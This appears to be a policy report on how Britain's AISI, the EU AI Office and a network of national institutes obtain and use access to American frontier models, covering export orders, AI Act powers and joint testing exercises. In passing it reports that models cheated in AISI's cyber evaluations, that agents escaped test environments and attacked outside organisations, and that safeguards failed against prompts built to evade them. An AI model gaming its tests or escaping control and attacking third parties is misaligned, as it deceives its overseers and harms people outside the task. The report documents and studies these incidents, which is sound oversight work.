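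The ministers asked companies to meet the government's basic security standard, discuss cyber risk at their next board meeting and sign up for free warnings from the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). They acknowledged that companies should take the same steps against ordinary attacks. AISI's findings made the advice more urgent but did not change it much.

### The American export order of June 2026

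On 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order asking AI companies to submit models voluntarily for safety testing 30 days before general release. Lobbying had reportedly cut this period from 90 days, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). According to RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, the order gave the US government access to models before any trusted partner, and a classified threshold determined which models it covered. Allies therefore could not tell from the published rules which models Washington would see first.

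A week later, Anthropic launched Fable 5, a version of Mythos 5 with stronger safeguards for public use. An American company then told senior officials that researchers had found a way past such safeguards. The method could let someone use the model to find unknown software flaws and write code to exploit them, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Anthropic maintained that the weaknesses were minor and common to other models.

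On 12 June, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, a private notice that a company needs a licence for certain exports. Commerce had often used such letters to stop sales of chips to particular Chinese customers. This one covered every foreign national, including those employed by Anthropic. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* describes this as unprecedented. One peer told the Lords that Anthropic had less than 90 minutes to comply.

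| Date | What the US government did | Who could use the models afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 12 June | Required a licence for any foreign access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | No customers, because Anthropic switched both off worldwide |
| 26 June | Exempted "certain trusted partners" and their foreign staff from the licence for Mythos 5 | Selected American companies and agencies, Mythos 5 only |
| 30 June | Lifted the restrictions on both models | From 1 July, anyone could use Fable 5, while Mythos 5 stayed limited to approved organisations |

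The order's legal basis was disputable. Commerce cited its power to control emerging technologies essential to national security, and a rule against exports that might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. But Mayer Brown notes that Commerce had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely does not count as an export. Congress was also considering a bill to give Commerce this authority, which would be unnecessary if Commerce already had it. An American customer of Anthropic with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. Anthropic had complied within a day, however, so even a strong legal case would have come too late to prevent foreign users from losing access.

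The British government said little about AISI's own access in those weeks. On 16 June, the minister told the Lords that AISI had tested both models before launch, that they were now unavailable worldwide and that Britain was in touch with Washington. She did not say whether AISI could still run them. It probably could not, since the order covered all foreign nationals and the exemptions of 26 June went to American organisations. Chatham House also describes the American measures as restricting access for foreign safety institutes. Anthropic had offered the European Union access to Mythos earlier that month, but the EU lost it within days.

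Britain kept the results it already had. AISI's findings about a model stayed valid as long as that model did not change, unlike the intelligence Ukraine lost, which was about troops and missiles that moved every day. Britain's main loss was probably the chance to investigate the dispute behind the order. Washington and Anthropic disagreed about how serious the new weakness was, and AISI had the expertise to judge but probably had no model to test.

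A future cutoff could be easier to impose. The June order also cut off American customers, but Fable 5 returned only after a system for checking nationality was in place, according to SC Media UK's *What US AI Restrictions Mean For UK Security Leaders*. If Anthropic can now exclude only foreigners, Washington could repeat the order with less disruption to Americans.

### American testers first

On 1 September, Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without giving it to AISI, the first time it had excluded AISI from pre-release testing. British officials feared a "wider protectionist shift" among American technology companies, according to Financial Times reporting cited in ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. The Cabinet Office replied that AISI had tested OpenAI's most powerful model, GPT-6 Astra, the week before.

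It was unclear who had made the decision. Anthropic did not explain it, but said in its launch announcement that it was working with the American government to extend access to partners at home and abroad.

AISI was also under pressure from Parliament. Liam Byrne, chair of the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee, had complained to AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, that AISI had taken almost two months to answer a request for a meeting (Byrne (2026), in *Business and Trade Committee meeting*). In a letter to Byrne published that month, de Zoete wrote that, according to Anthropic, no organisation outside the United States had Mythos 5.1 (reported in ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). So Anthropic had treated Britain like other countries outside the United States, despite their close relationship.

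On 24 September, Politico revealed that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from AISI until after an American review. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cyber security. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg. Two days before the report, Anthropic had launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna.

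The stated aim was to secure American systems before partners received the models. A senior official told Politico that the companies were American and that this had been "our policy with every new frontier model" (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*).

There is a reasonable security case for limiting early access, since each extra group that receives a powerful hacking model might leak it or lose control of it. AISI had recently disclosed that, during a cyber test it ran with Mythos 5, AI agents took sustained action against real people and organisations without permission.

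But a head start for American defenders also delays British ones. A hospital in Leeds may run the same software as a hospital in Ohio, with the same flaws. If only American agencies know what a new model can do to that software, the hospital in Leeds stays exposed for longer.

The official's claim about past policy is hard to assess. AISI had tested Mythos 5, Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra before their public release, which is consistent with the claim if American agencies tested each model first. That order would still be a change from late 2024, when the British and American institutes jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before deployment.

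British officials played down the effect of the request, and ministers never confirmed that AISI had lost access to anything beyond Mythos 5.1. In October, AI minister Kanishka Narayan announced that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to The Indian Express. Cavanaugh and Camilleri, citing the Telegraph, write that access returned after 17 days.

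That number appears to count from Politico's report, so it may not measure how long AISI went without new models. The White House could have made its request earlier, and Anthropic had already withheld Mythos 5.1 for more than three weeks. The model Narayan named also came from Google, which was not one of the two companies in Politico's report. AISI's later tests of GPT-6.2 Astra confirm that it was receiving OpenAI's newest models again. Narayan did not say whether AISI had received Mythos 5.1.

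Even 17 days could matter a great deal if they fell just before a release. They included about 12 working days, more than half of the 20 that Charnock and colleagues propose as the minimum for an evaluation.

### Zero Energy

By the end of the year, AISI was again publishing results that no other government had made public, including December's Zero Energy report, described in the first section. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the range, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

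GPT-6.2 Astra solved the simulation in all 12 attempts, and GPT-6 Astra solved it in all 11 completed attempts. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that an unrelated technical fault cut short a twelfth run. These results are much more conclusive than April's three in ten. If GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate were below about 78%, it would succeed 12 times in a row less than 5% of the time. The five-hour time in some news reports came from its fastest run, which cost about $50.

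The range was also much harder than The Last Ones, because AISI had not planted a route for the models to find. AISI built the network with SpecterOps, an American security company, and the NCSC helped review the design. It gave the models an objective and no other guidance. According to Help Net Security, the models formed and tested hypotheses about the network's defences and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges.

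Besides the caveats in the first section, AISI noted that the systems lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards and that the goal was narrow. AISI also did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker. The faulty router effectively let the models start inside the network, so the next version will include one test that starts outside and one that starts inside, which will let AISI measure both how hard it is to get in and what a model can do afterwards.

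Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, warned organisations not to read the results as evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British companies' networks without human help. According to Infosecurity Magazine, he also said the simulated network may have been more secure than many real ones.

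Haigh advised organisations to:

- fix vulnerabilities within hours rather than days
- take services off the internet if they don't need to be there
- disconnect old systems that nobody can update or monitor
- keep tested backups and practise responding to an attack
- review any risk assessment from 2025 or earlier.

Haigh acknowledged that none of this was new, but AISI's work added a rough deadline. It had found that models anyone can download trail the best ones by four to six months, so he expected them to match Astra's hacking ability during 2027. Organisations could therefore plan for a time when attackers would need neither OpenAI's permission nor a way around its safeguards.

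### How secure and useful Britain's access is

Either the developers or the American government can cut off AISI's access to models, and British legislation could solve only part of this problem. If Parliament required developers to submit models for testing, a company that refused would face a penalty. But if the American government banned a company from sharing a model, the company would have to break one country's law, and an American company would probably obey American law. The British law might still help by giving companies a reason to argue for an exemption from the ban.

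Anthropic appears to have agreed to the September request, so Washington may not need a formal ban. Companies that need the government's goodwill on export controls and contracts have good reason to comply with such requests.

AISI can check developers' claims much better than most governments can. It designs its own tests, runs them on models without the usual safeguards and can read everything the models did. Being able to read everything matters because in July AISI found that models had cheated in all of its cyber evaluations. A government that received only a score would not know whether the model had cheated to get it. But AISI still has little information about training, and it depends on developers to give it the same model they release.

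AISI's results have usually come early enough to be useful. It published its findings on Mythos Preview while the public still had no access to the model, and it tested Mythos 5 and Fable 5 before launch. But early access does not guarantee early discovery. AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before its release around the start of September, yet it published the Zero Energy result three months later. Until it finished building the range, AISI had no comparable way to show what the model could do to a hardened network.

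When AISI finds a problem, the government can warn companies and regulators, and developers can repair their safeguards. The minister told the Lords that basic security measures make the new models less effective, so warnings can reduce harm even though AISI cannot block a launch.

Britain has few substitutes for the models AISI borrows. When Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1, AISI still had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, but a few weeks later the White House's request covered both companies. During the Lords debate, Lord Tarassenko, an adviser to the Alan Turing Institute, proposed that Britain train its own model for "millions of pounds, not billions of dollars". Like the European model in the Galileo comparison, a British model would be more useful for running public services than for learning about American models.

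The British government prefers to develop technologies that other countries need, especially AI hardware, in the hope of gaining bargaining power. AISI may already give Britain some bargaining power. Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that it has found dozens of vulnerabilities by testing models before release. American developers lose this free help when they exclude AISI, which may be partly why access returned in October, although neither government has said so.

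### What Britain gained over an American briefing

New Zealand belongs to the same intelligence alliance as Britain, but its cyber security centre's public guidance on frontier models relied on Anthropic's report for what Mythos Preview could do (NCSC New Zealand's *The implications of frontier AI models for cyber defence*). British ministers could cite tests by their own institute. New Zealand may have known more in private, but it could only repeat the developer's claims to its companies.

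The two countries nevertheless gave similar advice, telling organisations to get their ordinary security controls in order. Direct access gave Britain stronger grounds for this advice, and those grounds may have persuaded more companies to follow it, but the access did not lead Britain to a different policy. Better evidence would have mattered more if Anthropic had exaggerated, because Britain could have avoided a false alarm that New Zealand would have had trouble detecting.

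Britain could also choose what to test. An American briefing would cover what American agencies thought important and were willing to share. AISI could design Zero Energy with advice from the NCSC, which knows how British organisations protect their networks, and then publish the costs, failures and mistakes along with the main result. AISI has also trained staff who can judge whether an American claim is plausible. They would still be useful if access were interrupted, although their knowledge would go out of date as new models appeared.

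These advantages protect Britain better against false claims than against withheld information. Unlike the receiver in Crawford and Sobel's model, AISI can check what it is told, but only about AI systems that the US government lets it access.

A rule that American agencies always test first would make this worse, even if AISI eventually received every model. The agencies would know what a model could do before Britain saw it, so they could share unremarkable models quickly and delay those with abilities they wanted to keep to themselves. No public evidence suggests that they have done this. But if a model arrived late, Britain could not tell whether it was unusually dangerous or had only been waiting in a queue, which is the problem Dye described.

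### Whether AISI's readers now depend on London

Other governments have shown a lot of interest in AISI's work. After the Mythos Preview evaluation, technology secretary Liz Kendall said that many countries wanted to learn from it and that Britain would work with "middle powers" such as France, Germany and Canada, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). AISI signed an agreement with Australia's institute in May, and Britain issued a joint statement with Germany in June.

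Governments that rely on AISI's reports give Britain some power over what they know. The New York Times reported that AISI keeps much of its research private and shares it only with certain government agencies and companies. Foreign readers cannot tell what AISI has left out. They might also worry that AISI softens its public findings because it needs developers' goodwill to get access to their next models.

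AISI's record gives some reason to doubt this. On 28 September, four days after Politico reported the White House's request, AISI published a finding that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. AISI had good reason to avoid annoying OpenAI that week. It also disclosed an embarrassing incident of its own with Mythos 5. These disclosures suggest that AISI will publish unwelcome results, although they don't rule out that it has withheld others.

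Britain has less power over the governments that read AISI's reports than Washington has over Britain, because it can stop publishing but cannot take back reports they have already read. AISI also gives away Inspect, the software it uses to run evaluations, and several national institutes already use it and could continue to do so if AISI closed. A government that lost AISI's reports would still have the developers' announcements and whatever Washington told it. It would be about as well informed as before AISI existed, unless it had relied on AISI instead of training its own evaluators.

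AISI is therefore a valuable second opinion but a poor backup. Its readers may find out if Washington makes a false claim about a model that AISI has tested, but they lose the British account if Washington stops AISI from getting the model. They depend on Washington for access as much as before, and they now also depend on London to run its tests well and describe them honestly. For example, they know about the faulty router in Zero Energy only because AISI chose to disclose it.

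## The European Union's legal right to evaluate models

Britain can test American models only while developers and the White House agree to it, but the European Union has a legal right to do so. Its AI Act lets the European Commission, the EU's executive, demand information about a general-purpose AI model, test the model, ask for changes to it and fine a developer that refuses. The Commission has been able to use these powers, through its AI Office, since 2 August 2026. None of the 27 member states hosts a frontier developer, so the EU's experience is the best evidence so far of how much non-leading states gain from a legal right to access.

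### From questions to fines

The Act's strictest rules cover models with "systemic risk". It presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computational operations has this risk. Developers must evaluate these models, reduce the risks they find and report serious incidents. The Commission can question developers under Article 91, test their models under Article 92, ask for changes under Article 93 and impose fines under Article 101.

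| Provision | What the Commission can do | What it needs first |
|---|---|---|
| Article 91 | Demand the documents that the Act makes developers keep, and other information | For other information, a need for it in judging whether the developer complies |
| Article 92 | Evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so | Consultation with the AI Board, and either insufficient information under Article 91 or a systemic risk to investigate |
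| Article 93 | Ask a developer to comply, add safeguards, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model | A measure that is "necessary and appropriate"; for safeguards, also an evaluation that raised serious concern |
| Article 101 | Fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | An intentional or negligent breach, which includes refusing access, and a chance for the developer to respond |

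Under Article 91, the Commission can fine a developer for an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer. It could therefore ask for a complete list of the tests a developer ran and fine the developer for any omissions it discovered. The AI Office has opened a whistleblowing channel that could help reveal such omissions, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

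Article 92 allows the AI Office to evaluate a model to check compliance or to investigate a systemic risk. The Office can evaluate for compliance only after finding that the information it gathered under Article 91 is insufficient, but it can investigate a systemic risk without first requesting information. The Act's scientific panel, a group of independent experts, can prompt such an investigation with a formal alert, though the Act's wording does not require one before the Office investigates. The Office must consult the AI Board, which represents the member states, but the Board has no veto.

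The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the Commission ask for a model's source code, its trained parameters, the infrastructure that hosts it and every level of access that the developer's employees have. For the model itself, this access is at least as deep as AL3, the highest level that Charnock and colleagues describe. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logging, so that the developer cannot see what the testers tried.

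If the Commission uses outside experts, it must take into account any contract they had with an AI developer in the previous 12 months. This rule protects the experts' independence, but it could shrink the pool of available experts, because evaluators often gain experience of frontier models by working with developers.

In urgent cases the Commission can keep a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings, if it has preliminary evidence of a breach. It can also turn a developer's offer to reduce a systemic risk into a binding commitment. AISI has no comparable powers. The Commission could fine a developer with annual turnover of €50 billion up to €1.5 billion.

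### What the Code of Practice adds

Developers can show that they comply with the Act by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document from July 2025. Its signatories include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and IBM, according to Mondaq's *New Era Of Compliance In The EU For Large General-purpose AI Models*.

Under the Code, signatories should give external evaluators "appropriate" access, information and time. As Charnock and colleagues point out, its only guidance is that "appropriate" may mean best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. They match these three standards to their three access levels, and suggest the lowest level for a minor update and the highest for a step change in capabilities. Given AISI's results, Mythos Preview would have been a good candidate for the highest level. But the levels are a proposal, and a developer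 could interpret the Code as requiring less access.

Signatories also promise to send the AI Office a report on a model's risks by the time the model is released, and may redact only what national security law requires. The AI Office can therefore receive test results without making a request under Article 91. However, the report may arrive on the day of release, too late for anyone to prepare. An American secrecy order could also remove the most important findings, because of the exception for national security.

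### Mythos before August 2026

The Commission could not yet enforce any of this when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026. Politico contacted eight national cybersecurity agencies in Europe, and only Germany's said it was talking to Anthropic about the model. The German agency had learned something about how Mythos worked but could not test it, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*. AISI published its evaluation of Mythos the same month.

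By 11 May the Commission had met with Anthropic four or five times without getting access. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier avoided saying whether it had asked for access, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. Anthropic had also declined to meet members of the European Parliament, citing short notice.

OpenAI took the opposite approach and offered the Commission GPT-5.5-Cyber, a model for finding and exploiting software flaws. George Osborne, the former British finance minister who led the talks for OpenAI, said the company wanted to help defend Europe's institutions, utilities and infrastructure. LaCasse's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* also describes competitors presenting themselves as alternatives while access to other models remained uncertain. When Regnier confirmed the offer, the Commission had not decided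 whether the model should go to the AI Office, its own cybersecurity staff or ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

The offer gave Europe another tool for finding flaws, but it was a weak substitute for testing Mythos. The US government could also block access to either model.

Anthropic may have held back for several reasons. *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model* (Schaefer, 2026) reports that Washington opposed wider access on security grounds. Harry Law, a Cambridge researcher quoted in the article, suggested that Anthropic wanted skilled testers and a low risk of leaks, and called the AI Office an "unknown quantity" compared with AISI. The Commission had also given no details of how it would keep the model secure.

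Hans de Vries, a former member of ENISA's management board, did not think the delay was dangerous. He told Parliament that companies were already using less sophisticated AI models to find and patch their own flaws. On this view, Europe could do much of the defensive work without Mythos. But it could not check how much more capable Mythos was than those models, which mattered for deciding how urgent that work was.

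Anthropic met the Commission in San Francisco on 29 May and then offered ENISA a place in Project Glasswing, which lets selected organisations use Mythos to find vulnerabilities. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) describes this as the first offer of Mythos to an EU agency. Agence Europe's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model* reports that the two sides still had to agree on secure arrangements. The US export order of 12 June came before ENISA had working access.

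Anthropic then told ENISA that it would not get access after all. Some American companies in the programme, including Cisco and the industrial security firm Dragos, kept the older Mythos Preview, according to The Next Web's *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*. It was unclear how Anthropic decided who could continue. The American order and Anthropic's choices within it together left the EU without a model that American defenders could still use.

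### Requests and access since August

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mätzler, whose firm represents AI developers in Europe, dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. The earlier date fits better because *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported them on 26 August.

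One set of requests covered safety, security, external evaluations and how developers monitor their models after release. Another, sent to more than 30 companies, covered copyright and training data. The Commission did not name the companies that received the safety questions. Its executive vice-president for technology, Henna Virkkunen, said that some leading developers had received no request because they were already in close dialogue with the Commission, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026).

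On 10 September, the Commission announced that ENISA was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5, about 22 weeks after Anthropic unveiled the first version of Mythos. ENISA did not get the newer Mythos 5.1, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026). Newman's *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model* (2026) reports that ENISA got OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra within about a week of its release and had previously received GPT-5.6-Cyber.

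ENISA's access looks discretionary, like AISI's. Article 92 of the AI Act gives testing power to the AI Office, not ENISA, and the Commission credited "constructive engagement" with Anthropic rather than a legal demand. The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* nevertheless presents ENISA's testing as one of the first clear examples of the Act at work. Neither Anthropic nor the Commission has said which safeguards were on in the version of Mythos 5 that ENISA received, so outsiders cannot tell whether its tests could reveal what the model can do without them.

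The law may still have helped ENISA get access. In May, Regnier said the Commission would ensure it got access to Mythos, "if needed", once the new powers took effect. ENISA received Mythos 5 less than six weeks after they did. However, Anthropic had first offered access in May, and the US government had since eased its restrictions. The Commission has not said whether the threat of enforcement made a difference.

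The Commission sent further requests to OpenAI and Anthropic in October, after both companies disclosed that their AI agents had escaped from test environments and attacked outside organisations. OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, and Anthropic's attacked three organisations. The Commission asked for details and whether the attacks had affected anyone based in the EU.

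On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month or in January. A spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. No public record shows that the Commission has evaluated any model under Article 92.

The Commission could have run an evaluation before opening formal proceedings, because the implementing regulation lets it use its investigative powers before that stage. It may have wanted to finish asking its questions first, as the compliance route requires, or it may have lacked the staff to run the tests. By then it had held its powers for four months, which is how long AISI estimated frontier cyber capabilities take to double.

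### Models that are not on the European market

The Act mainly regulates models that developers have placed on the EU market. Laura Caroli, who helped draft it, told Politico that the EU had no binding power over Anthropic in April because Mythos was not on that market. The Commission's guidelines also treat a model that a company uses only internally as placed on the market if that use is essential to a product or service in the EU or affects the rights of people there.

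This could cover an unreleased model that operates a service for European customers. It is less clear whether it covers a model that wrote much of the service's code, since the developer could argue that its engineers might have written the code without the model.

Tests before release are harder to access. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can evaluate models before release. But a Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said the Commission would not apply the rules during the testing phase. The Act would apply if a model escaped from testing and affected the EU market, as in the Hugging Face attack. According to the article, companies are likely to challenge this reading because some lawyers think the Act covers only models already on the market.

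The Act also exempts research. According to Bloomberg's sources, the Commission may try to get around this exemption by treating the escapes as a failure to assess risk during internal research. Even if that argument succeeds, the Commission would have a right to investigate only after an accident, and the AI Office would still lack the early access that AISI had to Mythos Preview.

The AI Act does not cover military uses, as the AI Office's director, Lucilla Sioli, told Parliament (Agence Europe, *MEPs warn that EU rules are inadequate to deal with AI models*). European governments would still need intelligence to learn about a secret military model.

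### When American law forbids access

An American ban on foreign access would conflict with the AI Act, as it would with a British testing law. The Commission can impose a large fine, but American export law allows prison sentences as well as fines, and the developer's managers and computers are mostly in the United States. The developer would probably obey the ban and contest the European fine in court.

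The June order restricted foreign nationals, so the Commission could try appointing American experts. But those experts would have to report to the Commission, and the US government could extend the order to cover their findings.

European law should be more useful against informal pressure. When the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic in September to withhold models from AISI, neither company could cite a legal duty to Britain. A company facing a formal demand under Article 92 could tell the White House that complying with an informal request would expose it to a fine. Washington would then have to issue a binding order, which takes more effort, attracts attention and could be challenged by American customers or courts.

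Washington can also put pressure on the Commission. President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies, and Bloomberg reports that formal proceedings could raise tensions. If the Commission fears tariffs, it may decide not to make a demand it is legally entitled to make. Outsiders might not know, because the Act permits the AI Office to evaluate models but does not require it to.

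### Whether the AI Office can run the tests

In June, 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. The Next Web later reported that the office's enforcement team had 36 people. AISI has about 100 staff and, unlike the AI Office, does not have to enforce a law as well as run tests.

The AI Office has struggled to hire. The Decoder reports that its rigid pay scales deter people from industry, and that recruitment takes so long that candidates accept other jobs. Some of its officials thought it had too few staff and too little authority to handle a major crisis, according to Politico reporting that LaCasse cites. The office has since appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing.

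The Commission also plans to pay for outside help. In *Commission presents EU Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), it promises a new EU evaluation capacity in 2027 and a secure platform where ENISA and the Commission's research service can test AI in simulated networks. Until these exist, the AI Office can appoint members of its scientific panel directly, without a new selection procedure.

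Hungary has proposed stationing EU safety teams inside frontier developers. In November the AI Office invited experts to a January workshop on a similar idea, "embedded evaluation". Independent evaluators would work inside a developer for an extended period, with much the same access as employees. The office already has the legal power to demand that level of access, but the European Commission's *Call for participants* still asks basic questions about what evaluators should see, how long they should stay, and when a developer may redact their reports.

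Martino Lena (2026) argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’* that access would not be enough. Developers also decide what "safe" means, what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing, and the Act does not require them to disclose these as decisions. For example, a developer might stop testing a model's hacking ability after ten failed attempts. The AI Office could check all ten records and find no errors, yet a dangerous model could still have passed because ten attempts were too few. Lena proposes a public classification that would reveal such choices but leave them to developers.

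### Who may see the results

An Estonian or Portuguese minister has no personal right to an Article 92 report. Each government has a seat on the AI Board, and through it receives advance notice that the AI Office is considering an evaluation. The Commission can also share information with national authorities, but Article 78 of the Act requires everyone involved to protect trade secrets, source code and security interests. Article 78 does not stop the Commission from warning member states about a danger.

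The Commission can share confidential material with foreign regulators that have an agreement with it guaranteeing adequate protection. Japan or Brazil could therefore benefit from a European evaluation, but only with the Commission's consent. Publication is slower because, in formal proceedings, a developer has a week to object before the Commission discloses anything the developer claims is confidential. The Commission can overrule the objection, after at least another week, if the material is not secret or the interest in disclosure outweighs the interest in secrecy.

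For most member states, this arrangement is still better than asking Anthropic separately, as the eight national agencies might have had to do. The AI Office can credibly threaten a fine, which no small country could do alone. Member states also have votes and seats in EU institutions, while countries that read AISI's reports have no equivalent say in London. But member states depend on the AI Office to choose the right models, test them well and pass on what it finds, and their national agencies need enough expertise to question its conclusions.

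### Market leverage and withheld models

The EU's main bargaining power comes from its market. A developer can avoid an evaluation by not selling a model there, so the EU has leverage only if the developer would rather grant access to the model than give up EU sales.

A developer can sell a model in Europe and give the AI Office access to it, sell it and refuse access, or stay out of Europe. Giving access is its best choice only if the cost of doing so, including delay and the risk of a leak, is less than both the expected penalty for refusing and the profit it would otherwise expect from the model in Europe. If the cost exceeds the penalty, refusing is better than giving access, and if it exceeds the profit, so is staying out.

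Suppose a popular chatbot would earn €2 billion in Europe, giving the EU access to it would cost the developer €100 million, and the developer expects a 40% chance of a €1.5 billion fine if it refuses. The expected penalty is €600 million, so the developer cooperates. Now suppose a restricted hacking model would earn only €50 million in Europe, with the other numbers unchanged. The developer would do better to keep that model out of Europe, and raising the fine would not change that.

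The EU's leverage is therefore weakest over models that developers sell to few customers, which may include the most dangerous ones. Anthropic, for example, limited Mythos Preview to roughly 200 organisations. An American ban also weakens the EU's leverage, because it adds the penalties for breaking American law to *C*.

The calculation leaves out the goodwill a developer gains by cooperating, which may be worth more than the profit from one model. OpenAI offered GPT-5.5-Cyber before the Commission could demand anything, probably in part because it wanted European governments as customers. A developer that withheld every powerful model would also give Europeans a reason to buy from its rivals.

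There is little evidence so far that the Act has driven frontier models out of Europe. Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from ENISA, but it also withheld the model from AISI, which has no legal power to demand it. OpenAI gave ENISA access to GPT-6 Astra a month after the Commission's powers took effect. But no developer is known to have undergone an Article 92 evaluation, so developers' willingness to sell in Europe now is weak evidence of what they would do if the Commission demanded a model's trained parameters.

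## Joint testing and shared reports among national AI institutes

Most states have neither Britain's agreements with American developers nor the EU's power to fine them. Some share access by pooling their testing through a network of national AI institutes, and many more do so by helping to produce a scientific report that summarises what others have published. How much a state gains from either depends on what evidence the group can get and whether the state has the people and equipment to use it.

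### A network without a duty to share

Ten institutes and government offices launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco on 21 November 2024. They came from Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not a member.

In its mission statement, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) planned to work on research, testing, guidance and the inclusion of countries at all levels of development. Members may test models together and share results from their own evaluations, but only "as appropriate". The statement does not define this phrase, so each member can decide what is appropriate. AISI could therefore have withheld its findings on Mythos Preview from Kenya or Canada without breaking a promise.

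In late 2025, after talks in San Diego, the group became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The new name dropped "safety" and emphasized the science of testing. This changed little in practice because the network's joint exercises had been about testing methods from the start.

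### Three joint exercises

The network has published three exercises. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) reports that a search had found no later one by October 2026.

| Exercise | Models | Tasks | Who ran the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Llama-3.1 405B | School mathematics, reading comprehension, ability in 14 languages | The United States, Britain and Singapore |
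| February 2025 | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 | Harmful requests in ten languages; hacking tasks | Singapore for the requests, with some repeats by Australia and Japan; Britain for the hacking |
| July 2025 | Four unnamed models, three of them open-weight | Fraud and data leaks in nine languages; 119 hacking tasks | Singapore for fraud and leaks, with variations by France and South Korea; Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office for the hacking |

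In the first exercise, three institutes gave the same model the same mathematics test and got different scores, including 89.9% for Singapore and 96.4% for the American institute. According to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, the teams shared their code, read the transcripts together, and found that their software differed in how it picked out the model's final answer and in how much it let the model write. Correcting the problem raised Singapore's score to 96.2% and cut its error rate from 10.1% to 3.8%, so more than 60% of the errors it first recorded came from the testing setup rather than the model.

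The gap was wider on the reading test, where the model scored 73.3% in Britain and 82.7% in the United States, though this time neither team had made a mistake. The British team gave the model basic instructions, while the American team asked it to reason step by step and spent time improving the instructions. The American method better shows what a determined attacker could get out of a model. A government that received only one of these scores would not know whether it reflected basic instructions or an effort to draw out the model's best performance.

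In the second exercise, members translated more than 6,000 prompts and judged whether the models' answers were safe and relevant. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that, on average, 85.1% of one model's answers and 73.7% of the other's were acceptable. Safeguards were usually slightly weaker outside English, and weakest against prompts written to get around them.

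A third model graded the answers, and people who knew each language checked its grades. They disagreed with it on 18.9% of the Japanese answers and 15.0% of the Telugu ones. The grading model often accepted answers that opened with a warning and then gave the harmful information. Canadian reviewers found that some prompts meant to test for copyright violations made no sense under Canadian law, because T. S. Eliot's work had been out of copyright there since 2016.

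The third exercise tested agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks with software tools. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports average pass rates on the fraud and leak tasks of about 46% for one agent and 23% for the other. The failures include harmless tasks that an agent botched as well as unsafe behavior. In English, the agents botched about 30% of the harmless tasks.

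On the tasks about leaking sensitive information, one agent's pass rate was eight percentage points higher in Farsi than in English. The Canadian team read what the agents had done and concluded that they were worse at following malicious instructions in Farsi, not more careful. It expected the agents to become less safe as their Farsi improved. A Farsi-speaking country that saw only the scores would have concluded that the agent was more careful in Farsi.

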